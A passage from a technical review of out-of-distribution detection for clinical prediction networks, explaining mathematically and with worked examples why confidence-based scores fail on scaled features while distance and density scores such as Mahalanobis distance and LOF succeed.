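The same calculation applies when the growing feature is a date. Hoffmann and Klein (2026), in *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, study networks that predict a patient's disease stage from a brain scan and the time of the scan. Time keeps increasing after training ends, while the scan's features stay within their usual range. They prove that confidence approaches 1 when any chosen subset of the inputs grows. Their proof assumes that the rows of $V$ differ, which is slightly too weak, because two rows could differ in the scan's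 columns but match in the time column. Increasing the time could then never separate those two classes.

They also simulated a disease with ten stages, training a network on about 15 months of data and testing it on the years before and after. Accuracy fell from 78% to 14%. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.64, so average confidence can't have been above about 78%. Confidence didn't fall with accuracy, but it also didn't reach the near-certainty of the limit for every patient, perhaps because a few years is too small a factor.

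### Exceptions

The requirement that $V$ have no zeros is stricter than necessary. Give the patient in the worked example a heart rate of −1 instead of 1. The first hidden unit is now off, and as the factor grows the final region has

$$V = \begin{pmatrix} -2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Three of the four entries are zero, yet confidence still approaches 1 because the survival logit grows without limit while the death logit stays at −1. Confidence approaches 1 when a single class has the largest value of $v_{cd}\,x_d$, because that class's logit then outgrows all the others. This condition can fail in three ways.

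If the network doesn't use the feature in the final region, column $d$ contains only zeros and confidence stays constant. This can happen even with a feature that matters for ordinary patients. For example, a network might use heart rate only through a unit like $h_2$ above, which is off for every value over 2. Confidence would then stop changing once the heart rate value passed 2, and a reading of 800 would get the same prediction as a moderately fast pulse.

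A value of exactly zero doesn't change either, since any multiple of zero is zero. Ulmer and Cinà's propositions don't account for this case. A standardised feature is zero when the patient is exactly average, which is rare for a real measurement but common if software fills gaps in the record with the training mean. Values near zero do change, but slowly. In the logistic regression at the start of this section, confidence reaches 99.9% when a value of $z = 1$ is multiplied by about 18, but a value of $z = 0.01$ must be multiplied by about 1,800.

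Finally, two classes can tie for the fastest growth. Suppose a model distinguishes early death, later death and survival, and its final region has

$$V = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

with no constants. A faster heart rate raises both death logits equally, so it rules out survival but provides no information on when the patient will die. Only body temperature separates the top two classes. With $z_2 = 0.5$ their logits always differ by 1, and confidence settles at 0.73, however absurd the heart rate.

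This example also contradicts Proposition 1. The matrix has no zeros, so the gradient should vanish according to the proposition. But in the limit the probability of early death is the sigmoid of $2z_2$, and at $z_2 = 0.5$ its rate of change with body temperature stays at 0.39 however large the heart rate becomes. The error is in a step of the proof that assumes one logit outgrows all the others, whereas here two grow at the same rate. Proposition 1 therefore also needs a no-ties condition, at least for the fastest-growing class. Its broader idea still holds, because confidence settles at a fixed value in all these exceptions, though not necessarily at 1.

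Exact ties between non-zero weights are unlikely after ordinary training, but ties at zero are more plausible because whole groups of units can be off. In an experiment with two features, Ulmer and Cinà found at least one zero in $V$ at about 6.3% of the points they plotted, all in one corner of the plane. Zeros are often harmless, as in the example of the patient with a slow pulse, so this figure probably overstates how often confidence fails to approach 1 in this experiment. It also comes from one small network and may not carry over to a model with hundreds of features.

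### Temperature scaling, images and smoother units

Temperature scaling, a common form of recalibration, divides all the logits by a constant $T$ before softmax. With $T = 2$, the logit of 48 at factor 100 in the first table becomes 24, and the model's confidence is still practically 1. Dividing by a constant can delay saturation but can't prevent it, because the logits keep growing as the factor increases.

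Hein and colleagues add that a reject option, which lets a classifier decline to answer when its confidence is low, doesn't help either, because confidence on these inputs isn't low. They conclude that fixing this requires a different architecture, such as a radial basis function network, whose units respond only near the training data.

The theorem does not strictly apply to images, because a pixel's brightness has a lowest and a highest permitted value, usually 0 and 1, and multiplying it by 1,000 would not give a valid image. But when Hein and colleagues forced their scaled noise images back into the permitted range, ordinary classifiers were still more than 95% confident about at least 98.7% of them.

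The theorem also covers only piecewise linear units. Many newer networks use the GELU, a smoothed version of the ReLU, and Ulmer and Cinà left open whether their results extend to it. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained small GELU networks to reproduce the curve $x^2$ between −3 and 3. One network returned about 1,100 at $x = 200$ and 1,180 at $x = -200$, where the correct answer is 40,000, so its output grew roughly linearly on both sides. Of the 15 networks, 14 behaved this way.

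Those networks predicted numbers instead of classes, and Rocha and colleagues limit their claim of unbounded growth to such models, noting that softmax outputs can't exceed 1. But logits are unbounded too. If they grow at different rates, the softmax probability of the class whose logit grows fastest approaches 1, so GELU classifiers should be about as vulnerable to feature scaling as ReLU classifiers. Layers that normalise a network's internal values could prevent this.

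### Losing the size of a value, or misreading it

The scores discussed so far, confidence and entropy, are both calculated from probabilities, which saturate. Once two logits differ by about 17, a computer using ordinary 32-bit numbers stores the larger probability as exactly 1. Beyond that, a heart rate 100 standard deviations above the mean looks the same as one 10,000 above it, and both look the same as a real patient with a very clear prognosis.

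Other output-based scores avoid this by working directly with logits. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, use the largest logit and treat an input as more likely OOD the smaller that logit is. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use the energy, which combines all the logits:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_c e^{f_c(x)}$$

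A high energy counts as a sign of an OOD input. When one logit is much larger than the rest, the energy is almost exactly the negative of that logit. Here are the scores for the worked example with two hidden units.

| Factor | Confidence | Entropy (nats) | Largest logit | Energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 3.5 | −3.7 |
| 10 | 0.99993 | 0.0008 | 20 | −20 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 200 | −200 |
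| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2,000 | −2,000 |

The largest logit and the energy preserve the size of the false heart rate, but in both scores that size counts as evidence for a class. By either score, the record at factor 1,000 looks the most familiar in the table. Reversing the energy score would make this record stand out, because no clean record has an energy near −2,000, but reversing the confidence score wouldn't separate it from clean records that also have a confidence of 1.

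Researchers had a good reason to treat large logits as a sign of familiarity. Liu and colleagues compared a picture of the kind their classifier had trained on with a photograph of a house number, a kind it had not trained on. Its confidence was almost the same for both, at 1.0 and 0.99, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Hendrycks and colleagues also reasoned that a classifier with hundreds of similar classes often divides its probability between several of them, so an ordinary picture can have low confidence and still produce a large logit.

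Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, suggest why this works for images. As they rotated pictures or added noise, the values in the network's later layers shrank. The network's fixed constants then dominated its output, and its predictions drifted towards the overall class frequencies in the training data, a cautious answer. They found the same drift across eight data sets of images and text, but not for inputs deliberately designed to fool the network.

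Feature scaling has the opposite effect on a ReLU network. In the final region, the hidden values grow in proportion to the factor, so the constants matter less and less. The two findings don't conflict, because rotating a picture changes its pattern without making its numbers enormous. Kang and colleagues' mathematical analysis also restricts inputs to a maximum length of 1, which rules out large factors. An energy score that works well on photographs therefore may not work on a table of measurements. *CORE* (2026), which introduces a detection method, describes a related weakness, that scores of this kind can't detect any OOD input that produces confident logits.

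The energy falls without limit if at least one logit rises with the corrupted value. But if all the logits fall at different rates, the energy rises and the detector catches the fault, even though confidence still approaches 1. Ordinary training doesn't determine which happens, because it adjusts the probabilities, and adding the same amount to every logit changes the energy but not the probabilities. The direction can also vary with the type of model. *CURE-OOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict survival from medical scans, reports that familiar scans produced strongly negative logits and unfamiliar scans produced less negative ones, so energy scores ranked them in the wrong order for most of the scanner-setting changes it tested.

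## Disagreement among several models

Given the false heart rate of 800, one network may confidently predict death and another survival, even if the two can predict equally well for real patients. If software runs each record through several such networks, their disagreement could reveal an unfamiliar value even though each network is confident.

Deep ensembles, MC dropout and Bayesian neural networks all rely on this hope. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its parameters θ, the posterior $p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})$, which favours settings that fit the training data $\mathcal{D}$. Its prediction is an average over all settings:

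$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})\, d\theta$$

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a realistic network, so researchers average $K$ predictions instead. These may come from separately trained networks, runs of one network with different units switched off, or networks drawn at random from an approximate posterior. *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that separately trained networks are not draws from a posterior, so their disagreement has no exact Bayesian meaning.

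*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, reports that models trained on the same data often disagree more where those data are sparse, but it treats disagreement as only a proxy for uncertainty about the parameters. According to *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that stand in for engineering simulations, the weakness of an ensemble is that it does not compare the input with the training data. It can detect unfamiliar inputs only if its members respond to them differently, and only an experiment can show whether they do.

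### Two measures of disagreement

Class variance is the variance of the members' probabilities for each class, averaged over the $C$ classes:

$$\bar\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(c \mid x)^2 - \left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(c \mid x)\right]^2\right)$$

With two classes, both have the same variance, so this is the variance of the predicted risk of death. It ranks records in the same order as the standard deviation used in the hospital tests.

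Mutual information is the part of the average prediction's entropy that comes from disagreement between members. The rest comes from uncertainty within each member's prediction. Mutual information also measures how much we would learn about the parameters from seeing the true outcome. If half the members predict death with certainty and the other half predict survival with certainty, the outcome will rule out half of them, but if they all make the same prediction, it will rule out none.

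### What happens as one feature grows

Ulmer and Cinà prove in their Theorem 1 that as one feature is multiplied by a growing factor, the confidence, entropy, class variance and mutual information of $K$ ReLU networks all converge to fixed values. Each network has its own linear regions, and the theorem assumes that the matrix $V$ in each network's final region has no zero entries.

The proof relies on Proposition 1, so it has the same problem with tied classes. A shorter argument avoids this problem for any given record. Each member's probabilities converge in its final region, so any continuous function of them, including all four scores, also converges. This argument needs no assumptions about zeros or ties. Those assumptions matter for the further claim that small changes to the other features eventually stop affecting the scores.

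Two invented ensembles, each with five members, illustrate possible fixed values. The formulas below give each member's lead for death (the death logit minus the survival logit) in its final region, as a function of standardised heart rate $z$.

| Member | Ensemble A | Ensemble B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −2 + 0.5z | −2 + 0.5z |
| 2 | −1.8 + 0.4z | −1 − 0.4z |
| 3 | −2.2 + 0.6z | −2.2 + 0.6z |
| 4 | −2.1 + 0.3z | −1.5 − 0.3z |
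| 5 | −1.9 + 0.7z | −1.9 + 0.7z |

For a patient with $z = 1$, both ensembles give the same five predictions. They part ways when we multiply $z$.

| Factor | A: average risk of death | A: mutual information (nats) | B: average risk of death | B: mutual information (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.003 | 0.18 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
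| 100 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

In ensemble A, every member's predicted probability of death approaches 1 as the scaling factor grows. The members approach it at different speeds, so their disagreement grows at first, but it has disappeared by factor 100. Disagreement in A would therefore reveal a moderate fault but not a gross one. In ensemble B, the predicted probability of death approaches 1 for three members and 0 for the other two. The average prediction settles at 0.6 and mutual information at 0.67 nats, close to its maximum of 0.69. A four-to-one split would give 0.50 nats. If all five members use the feature, mutual information can only approach 0, 0.50 or 0.67 nats, barring exact ties.

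### A fixed score can still be a high score

Ulmer and Cinà conclude that models of this kind can't reliably detect OOD inputs, because they carry over a fixed level of certainty from familiar to unfamiliar data. But a score that stops rising can still be a good detector, so the conclusion holds only if the limit is no higher than the scores of ordinary inputs. Ensemble B doesn't meet this condition, since its limit is more than 200 times its score for the clean record.

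The premise can be written in terms of the AUROC. Let $L$ be the limiting score of a random corrupted record and $S$ the score of a random clean one. As the factor grows,

$$\text{AUROC} \to P(L > S) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(L = S)$$

For a single network, $L$ is normally the lowest possible score, so the premise holds and the AUROC falls towards 0. For five members scored by mutual information, $L$ is 0 if they all agree and at least 0.50 otherwise, which is probably higher than an ordinary record's score. The AUROC then approaches roughly the share of corrupted records on which the members end up disagreeing.

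In the 2020 hospital tests, ordinary ensembles had AUROCs far below 0.5, so their members must have gone in the same direction on most records. If the direction had been random for each of five members, all five would have agreed on only one record in 16, and the AUROC would have approached 0.94. Larger ensembles would have agreed even less often. The agreement is unsurprising, because the members were trained on the same patients. If deaths became more common as heart rate rose, every member would learn the trend and extend it. MC dropout members are even more alike, because they share one set of weights.

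Ulmer and Cinà accept that a diverse set of models could in theory detect OOD inputs, and their experiment with artificial data supports this. They trained small classifiers on 500 points from the half-moons data set, in which two classes form interlocking crescents, and mapped the scores across the surrounding plane. With MC dropout, mutual information was correctly low around the training points, but it was also low in a long band that contained no data. An ordinary ensemble reduced this band, and an anchored ensemble almost removed it. All the scores levelled off far from the data, except along decision boundaries. The anchored ensemble therefore behaved as Theorem 1 predicts, but it still marked most of the region without data as uncertain. Class variance was less useful because it hardly changed across the plane, except in the anchored ensemble.

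### Why two models resisted the fall

The anchored ensemble was also one of the two classifiers that performed well in the hospital tests. Training penalises the squared distance between each network's parameters and that network's own random anchor, so parameters that the data barely constrain stay near their anchor values. Each network's slope outside the range of the data therefore depends partly on a random choice, which should make the networks disagree more often.

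Ulmer and colleagues suggest that the penalty that makes the networks diverse also stops them from converging on one good solution, and that this explains their slightly lower accuracy on mortality. The benefit of diversity also varied with the training dataset. Anchored ensembles trained on MIMIC-III were comparatively good at recognising eICU patients as unfamiliar, but those trained on eICU were not good at recognising MIMIC-III patients as unfamiliar.

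Bayes-by-Backprop, the other exception, is probably diverse because it trained poorly. Its mortality AUROC on MIMIC-III was low, at 0.63, and varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.08. Ulmer and colleagues suspect that its prior, the distribution assumed for the weights before training, was too simple for 588 features.

The coin-toss calculation shows why poor training can improve detection. Networks with random weights would each favor a random class when given an extreme value, so mutual information would detect most corrupted records even though the networks had learned nothing about patients. A high AUROC at a large scaling factor is therefore evidence that the members differ, but their predictions may still be useless.

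### Confidence that levels off below 1

*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) shows how much disagreement can restrain confidence in two-class networks whose weights follow a Gaussian distribution. In the final region, the lead for one class is a straight line with an uncertain slope. As the factor $\alpha$ grows, the mean of the lead, $m$, grows linearly and its variance, $v$, grows quadratically. The standard deviation therefore also grows linearly, and a fixed share of draws from the distribution continues to favour the other class.

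The averaged probability has no exact formula, so Kristiadi and colleagues use the probit approximation:

$$p \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. With unit coefficients, $m = \alpha$ and $v = \alpha^2$, the probability tends to $\sigma(\sqrt{8/\pi})$, or about 0.83. The exact limit is the share of draws with a positive slope, which is 0.84. The Gaussian network behaves like an ensemble in which 84 of 100 members become certain of death and 16 certain of survival.

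| Factor α | No variance (ordinary network) | Variance α² | Variance α³ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.51 |

In the middle column, confidence stays well below 1 but rises from 0.70 to 0.83, so the corrupted record looks safer than the clean one. Under the approximation, in a network without bias terms (the constants added in each layer), scaling up all of a record's features steadily raises its confidence towards a limit, and this holds for every record. Detection then depends on whether the limits for corrupted records are below the confidence of clean records in general.

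The limit also depends on how well the data determine the slope. If the mean slope is three times its standard deviation, instead of equal to it, the approximation gives a limit of 0.99. Gaussian weights may therefore give the least protection for features that clearly predict the outcome, such as a vital sign strongly related to mortality.

Kristiadi and colleagues mostly obtain the Gaussian with a Laplace approximation, which centres the distribution on the trained weights and makes it wide in directions where the fit worsens slowly. They prove that it's enough to do this for the last layer, and this requires no retraining. For two classes, the probit approximation also leaves the predicted class of every input unchanged. Increasing the prior variance, an adjustable setting, widens the distribution further. This reduces confidence far from the data, but also on ordinary inputs.

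The first far-away test used networks trained to separate the two most easily confused classes in each of four image collections. The OOD inputs were 2,000 images of uniform random noise, with pixel values multiplied by 100.

| Training images | Ordinary network: confidence on clean images / noise | AUROC | Last-layer Laplace: confidence on clean images / noise | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
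| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.9% / 100.0% | 0.002 | 79.4% / 67.5% | 0.996 |
| Objects and animals (CIFAR-10) | 96.3% / 98.9% | 0.113 | 76.4% / 50.6% | 0.995 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 99.4% / 98.8% | 0.505 | 80.7% / 51.2% | 0.998 |
| Objects and animals (CIFAR-100) | 94.5% / 100.0% | 0.015 | 66.7% / 53.5% | 0.936 |

The improvement is large, but confidence on clean images fell by 19 to 28 percentage points. The test also favoured the method, because Kristiadi and colleagues chose the prior variance partly by rewarding high uncertainty on uniform noise, the same kind of image they then enlarged for the test. A hospital couldn't match its tuning to future faults in this way, because it wouldn't know what they will be.

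A second test used all the classes in each collection and multiplied the noise by 2,000. The last-layer method reached an AUROC of at least 0.996 on three collections but only 0.096 on handwritten digits, where its confidence in the noise was 99.9%. The digits result doesn't fit the paper's claim that all the Bayesian methods performed well on far-away inputs. A Laplace approximation covering every layer scored 0.973 on the digits, but it took 151 seconds to process the CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 1.7 seconds for the last-layer version.

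Hoffmann and Klein have since applied a Bayesian last layer to a real case in which one feature, the date of a brain scan, keeps growing. They trained their Alzheimer's model on scans from 2005 to 2008 and tested it on later scans of people from the same study phase, 92 from 2016 to 2022 and 11 from 2023 to 2025. They report substantially better long-term predictions and prove that the model is less overconfident than its non-Bayesian counterpart. The samples are small, and the test dates are only a few training periods beyond the training data, a much smaller shift than scaling by a factor of 100. Better predictions also don't show that the model's uncertainty would identify the late scans.

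### Making the variance grow faster

In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) explain why Bayesian networks can remain overconfident. The variance of a network with finitely many ReLU units grows only quadratically, so its uncertainty grows no faster than the mean. Their remedy is to add infinitely many imaginary ReLU units, spaced regularly along each feature's axis, with random weights that average zero.

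A unit placed at $c$ is off until the feature passes $c$, and then contributes variance in proportion to $(x - c)^2$. For a positive value $x$, the contributions add up to

$$\int_0^x (x - c)^2\, dc = \frac{x^3}{3}$$

A mirror-image set of units handles negative values. The standard deviation now grows as $\alpha^{1.5}$, faster than the mean, so two-class confidence returns to 0.5, as in the last column of the table of factors. With $C$ classes, each probability tends to $1/C$. The extra units leave the average logits unchanged and add little variance near zero, where standardised data lie, so predictions for ordinary inputs should hardly change.

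Kristiadi and colleagues prove this for inputs whose features all grow together, but the method should also work when only one does. They average the added variance over the features, so a single absurd value can raise it, though by less when there are many features. For the false heart rate of 47.7 standard deviations, $x^3/3$ is about 36,000, and averaging over 588 features reduces it to about 62. This number is then multiplied by a tuned constant, so the result depends on the tuning. The added variance depends on how far the values are from the centre of the data, and would be the same even if all the fitted networks agreed.

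The researchers tested the extension on noise multiplied by 2,000, using three kinds of Bayesian network trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Average confidence fell from 46–65% to 22–30%. The ideal for ten classes is 10%, but the researchers averaged only ten random draws. If each draw is certain of a randomly chosen class, the class chosen most often gets 27.5% of the draws on average. Two of the three networks had an average confidence of exactly 27.5% on SVHN, so much of the remaining confidence probably comes from using too few draws.

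Another test is closer to feature scaling because it started from ordinary images. Kristiadi and colleagues multiplied 1,000 test images from each of the four collections by increasingly large factors. Confidence levelled off above the ideal without the extension, most clearly for handwritten digits, but reached the ideal at a small factor with it. However, they scaled every pixel at once, while the hospital tests changed only one of 588 features.

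The paper also includes results for ordinary deep ensembles on unscaled uniform noise. An ensemble trained on handwritten digits was 99.9% confident about the noise, with an AUROC of 0.43. The ensemble's AUROC was slightly lower than a single network's on CIFAR-10 (0.93 against 0.97) and slightly higher on SVHN (0.99 against 0.97). Averaging several networks therefore didn't reliably help, even with inputs in the normal range.

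### Disagreement before softmax

Kristiadi and colleagues also tested networks that predict a number, such as a house price, from a table of measurements. They drew 1,000 random points and multiplied every standardised feature by 2,000. With a last-layer Laplace approximation, the average error bar on the housing data rose from 0.4 to 823 even without the extra units, and to 2,504 with them. These networks have no softmax, so the disagreement between draws has no upper limit.

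A classifier's logits are also unbounded. In ensemble A, the standard deviation of the five members' logit leads rises from 0.2 on the clean record to 14 at factor 100, while mutual information falls to zero. All five members predict death by widely different margins, but softmax converts every margin to a probability near 1.

In *Logit Disagreement*, Raina (2025) used three scores to measure disagreement between logits from 500 posterior draws of image classifiers trained with Bayes-by-Backprop. Earlier work had found that mutual information detected OOD images less well than the entropy of the average prediction. The three scores matched or improved on mutual information and performed about as well as entropy.

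Those scores would probably lose their advantage under feature scaling, because they compare the relative sizes of the logits. Two of them divide each draw's logit for the predicted class by the sum over all draws, and the third measures the spread of the logits' logarithms. If the logits are all positive and grow in proportion to the scaling factor, the factor cancels out and the scores settle at fixed values, just as mutual information does. The plain standard deviation of the logits would keep growing. Raina tested unfamiliar pictures, not enlarged features, so it is still unknown how well the standard deviation would separate corrupted hospital records from clean ones.

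## Scores based on distance and density

A detector can measure how far a record lies from the training data instead of using the network's predictions. For a record with a single standardised feature $z$, the distance from the mean is $|z|$. Multiplying $z$ by 100 makes this distance 100 times larger, and the distance does not pass through a softmax, which would flatten the increase.

Suppose again that clean values follow a normal distribution and a tester multiplies them all by $\alpha$. The ratio of two independent normal values has a known distribution (the Cauchy), which gives the AUROC of this distance directly:

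$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan \alpha$$

The one-feature classifier with a logit of $-2 + 0.5z$ behaves in the opposite way on the same test.

| Factor | AUROC of the classifier's uncertainty | AUROC of the distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.999 |

The distance misses some records at factor 10 because many patients have values close to the mean. About 24% have a $z$ between −0.3 and 0.3, so their values stay within the usual range of −3 to 3 after the multiplication. At factor 100, only about 2% stay in that range.

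### Mahalanobis distance

With several features, a detector has to allow for the fact that some of them rise and fall together. The Mahalanobis distance does this with the training mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which holds the variances of the features and how strongly each pair varies together:

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu)}$$

For two standardised features with correlation $\rho$, this becomes

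$$D^2 = \frac{z_1^2 - 2\rho z_1 z_2 + z_2^2}{1 - \rho^2}$$

Let $z_1$ be heart rate and $z_2$ breathing rate, with a correlation of 0.6 chosen for illustration. Suppose a patient has $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0.5$, and we multiply only the heart rate.

| Factor | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $D^2$ | $D$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 147 | 12.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 15,532 | 124.6 |

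For large scaling factors, each extra standard deviation of heart rate adds 1.25 to the distance, instead of the 1 it would add if the features were uncorrelated. A patient with a racing heart would be expected to breathe fast too, so a normal breathing rate makes the high heart rate more unusual.

The correlation can also hide a small error. A patient with $z_1 = 0.1$ and $z_2 = 1$ has a distance of 1.18. Multiplying the heart rate by 10 reduces the distance to 1.12, because the heart rate now matches the breathing rate better.

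Other features can also hide an error. If a record has 588 independent, normally distributed features, its $D^2$ averages 588, with a standard deviation of about 34. A heart rate 3 standard deviations above the mean adds only 9, which is small compared with the ordinary variation between patients. The false heart rate of 800, at 47.7 standard deviations, adds about 2,275, which is easy to detect.

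### Neighbours

Mahalanobis distance summarises the training data with one mean and one covariance matrix. Nearest-neighbour distance compares the record with individual training records. Bershtman and Cohen (2026), in *Adapting Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Anomaly Detection*, define it as the average distance to the $k$ closest ones:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in N_k(x)} \lVert x_j - x \rVert$$

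where $N_k(x)$ is the set of those neighbours. If all the training heart rates lie between −3 and 3, a record with a heart rate of 47.7 is at least 44.7 away from every one of them, whatever its other features are. From there, the distance grows roughly in proportion to the factor.

The local outlier factor (LOF) divides a record's distance from its nearest neighbours by the typical distance between those neighbours and their own. An ordinary record scores about 1. If a corrupted record lies 45 away from neighbours that are typically 2 away from theirs, it scores roughly 22. The denominator depends only on the training data, so this score also keeps growing with the scaling factor.

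Both methods assume that the training data contain few faults of the kind they are meant to detect. Bershtman and Cohen compared detectors on 47 tables with many kinds of anomaly. With clean training data, nearest-neighbour distance on the original features averaged an AUROC of 0.85 and LOF averaged 0.83. When the training data contained anomalies, these figures fell to 0.74 and 0.65. A new anomaly can then have an old one as a close neighbour. For example, a detector trained on a hospital archive with many heart rates that have an added zero might miss the next one.

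Faults already in the training data also distort the standardisation. If 1% of the training heart rates were ten times too high, the mean in the earlier example would rise from 85 to about 93 and the standard deviation from 15 to 79. The false reading of 800 would then be only 9 standard deviations above the mean instead of 47.7.

Bershtman and Cohen's remedy is to give less weight to isolated training records. They combine this with distances measured inside TabPFN, a network pretrained on simulated tables, and reach an average AUROC of about 0.80 on contaminated data. Their test covers anomalies in general, so it doesn't show how much the remedy would help against scaling errors.

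### Densities and reconstructions

Probabilistic PCA, one of the two density-based models that worked in the 2020 hospital tests, is closely related to Mahalanobis distance. It fits a normal distribution whose covariance matrix combines a few main directions of variation with equal noise in all directions. For any normal distribution,

$$-\log p(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}D(x)^2 + \text{constant}$$

so the score rises with the square of the scaling factor. In the two-feature example, one main direction plus noise is enough to reproduce the covariance matrix exactly. The half-squared distance goes from 0.5 on the clean record to 74 at factor 10 and 7,766 at factor 100.

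An autoencoder's reconstruction error is usually the average squared difference between the original $n$ features and the reconstructed ones:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(x_j - \hat{x}_j)^2$$

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, explain that a well-trained linear autoencoder does the same job as PCA. With the two features above and a one-number code, it replaces each record with the nearest point on the line $z_1 = z_2$. The error is then $(z_1 - z_2)^2/4$, which is 0.06 for the clean record, 23 at factor 10 and 2,475 at factor 100. The code can only represent records in which heart rate and breathing rate rise together, so a record in which only one of them is enormous gets a large error.

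But a record can be absurd and still lie on the line. At $z_1 = z_2 = 100$ the error is zero, although the Mahalanobis distance is 112. Bouman and Heskes prove that every PCA and every well-trained linear autoencoder has this blind spot. If the columns of $V$ are the main directions, any record of the form $a = cV^\top$ comes back unchanged, since

$$aVV^\top = cV^\top V V^\top = cV^\top = a$$

and nothing limits the size of $c$. They also show it for a simple ReLU autoencoder and report similar behaviour in trained nonlinear networks. Probabilistic PCA doesn't share this blind spot, because its density also falls along the main directions.

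Multiplying a single feature usually moves a record off the line, so the standard test favors autoencoders. A software fault that multiplies several related features at once can produce a smaller reconstruction error than a single extreme value. If both features in the example grow by a factor of 100, the record moves to (100, 50) and the error is 625, about a quarter of the error when only the heart rate grows. This is still far above the clean record's 0.06, but an autoencoder could miss a fault that follows the usual correlations more closely.

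### The intensive-care benchmark

In *Unmasking the chameleons*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Cinà (2025; preprint 2023) used feature-scaling corruption to test a much wider range of scores. They trained networks to predict death on eICU and MIMIC-IV, a later version of the Boston intensive-care data, and multiplied one feature by 10, 100 or 1,000. For each factor, they averaged the results over 100 random draws of the feature and five training runs from different starting points.

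Seven of the detectors model the records without using a mortality classifier's output. The researchers call these density-based, though they include LOF. The other 17 use a trained classifier's probabilities, logits or internal values. The researchers applied those 17 to three types of network: an MLP, which is a plain network with fully connected layers; a ResNet, which adds shortcuts that carry values past some layers; and a transformer, which was less prone to overconfidence.

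The preprint gives the following AUROCs for eICU as percentages, where 50 is chance. ViM is a mixed score explained below. A normalising flow is a network that computes a density by reversibly transforming the data into a simple distribution.

| Model | Score | × 10 | × 100 | × 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No classifier | Local outlier factor | 84.4 | 89.4 | 90.5 |
| No classifier | Probabilistic PCA | 80.7 | 88.3 | 89.7 |
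| No classifier | Autoencoder | 80.5 | 88.4 | 90.0 |
| No classifier | Normalising flow | 70.2 | 82.1 | 87.7 |
| MLP | Confidence | 40.5 | 27.1 | 14.2 |
| MLP | Largest logit | 40.4 | 27.0 | 13.8 |
| MLP | Mahalanobis distance | 68.5 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| MLP | Nearest neighbours | 60.3 | 68.0 | 70.9 |
| MLP | ViM | 48.5 | 47.2 | 46.0 |
| ResNet | Confidence | 49.4 | 35.1 | 16.8 |
| ResNet | Largest logit | 49.0 | 34.7 | 18.5 |
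| ResNet | Mahalanobis distance | 74.4 | 88.9 | 91.3 |
| ResNet | Nearest neighbours | 69.5 | 84.8 | 87.9 |
| ResNet | ViM | 72.2 | 88.7 | 91.5 |

At factor 1,000, confidence has an AUROC of 14% and Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 89%, although both are computed from the same MLP and the same records. The network's internal values therefore still contain plenty of evidence of the fault, but the output-based scores either lose that evidence or rank corrupted records as more normal than clean ones. The largest logit does no better than confidence, and the energy score has the same AUROCs as the largest logit on the MLP. This is expected if a huge value usually produces a huge logit for some class.

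The pattern is the same on MIMIC-IV. At a scaling factor of 1,000, the MLP's confidence has an AUROC of 21.8%, compared with 84.7% for Mahalanobis distance in the same network and 86.6% for the autoencoder. On eICU, the scores that work level off near 90%, perhaps more because of the test's design than because of the detectors.

Whether a score uses the raw data or a distance inside a classifier matters most for small factors. At factor 10 on eICU, LOF reaches 84.4%, while the best distance in the table computed inside a network reaches 74.4%. At factor 1,000, the ResNet's Mahalanobis distance is slightly ahead of LOF. Azizmalayeri and colleagues consider factor 10 still challenging. *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI* (Azizmalayeri, 2026), the thesis that includes the benchmark, concludes more broadly that current methods detect obvious cases but struggle with subtler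 shifts.

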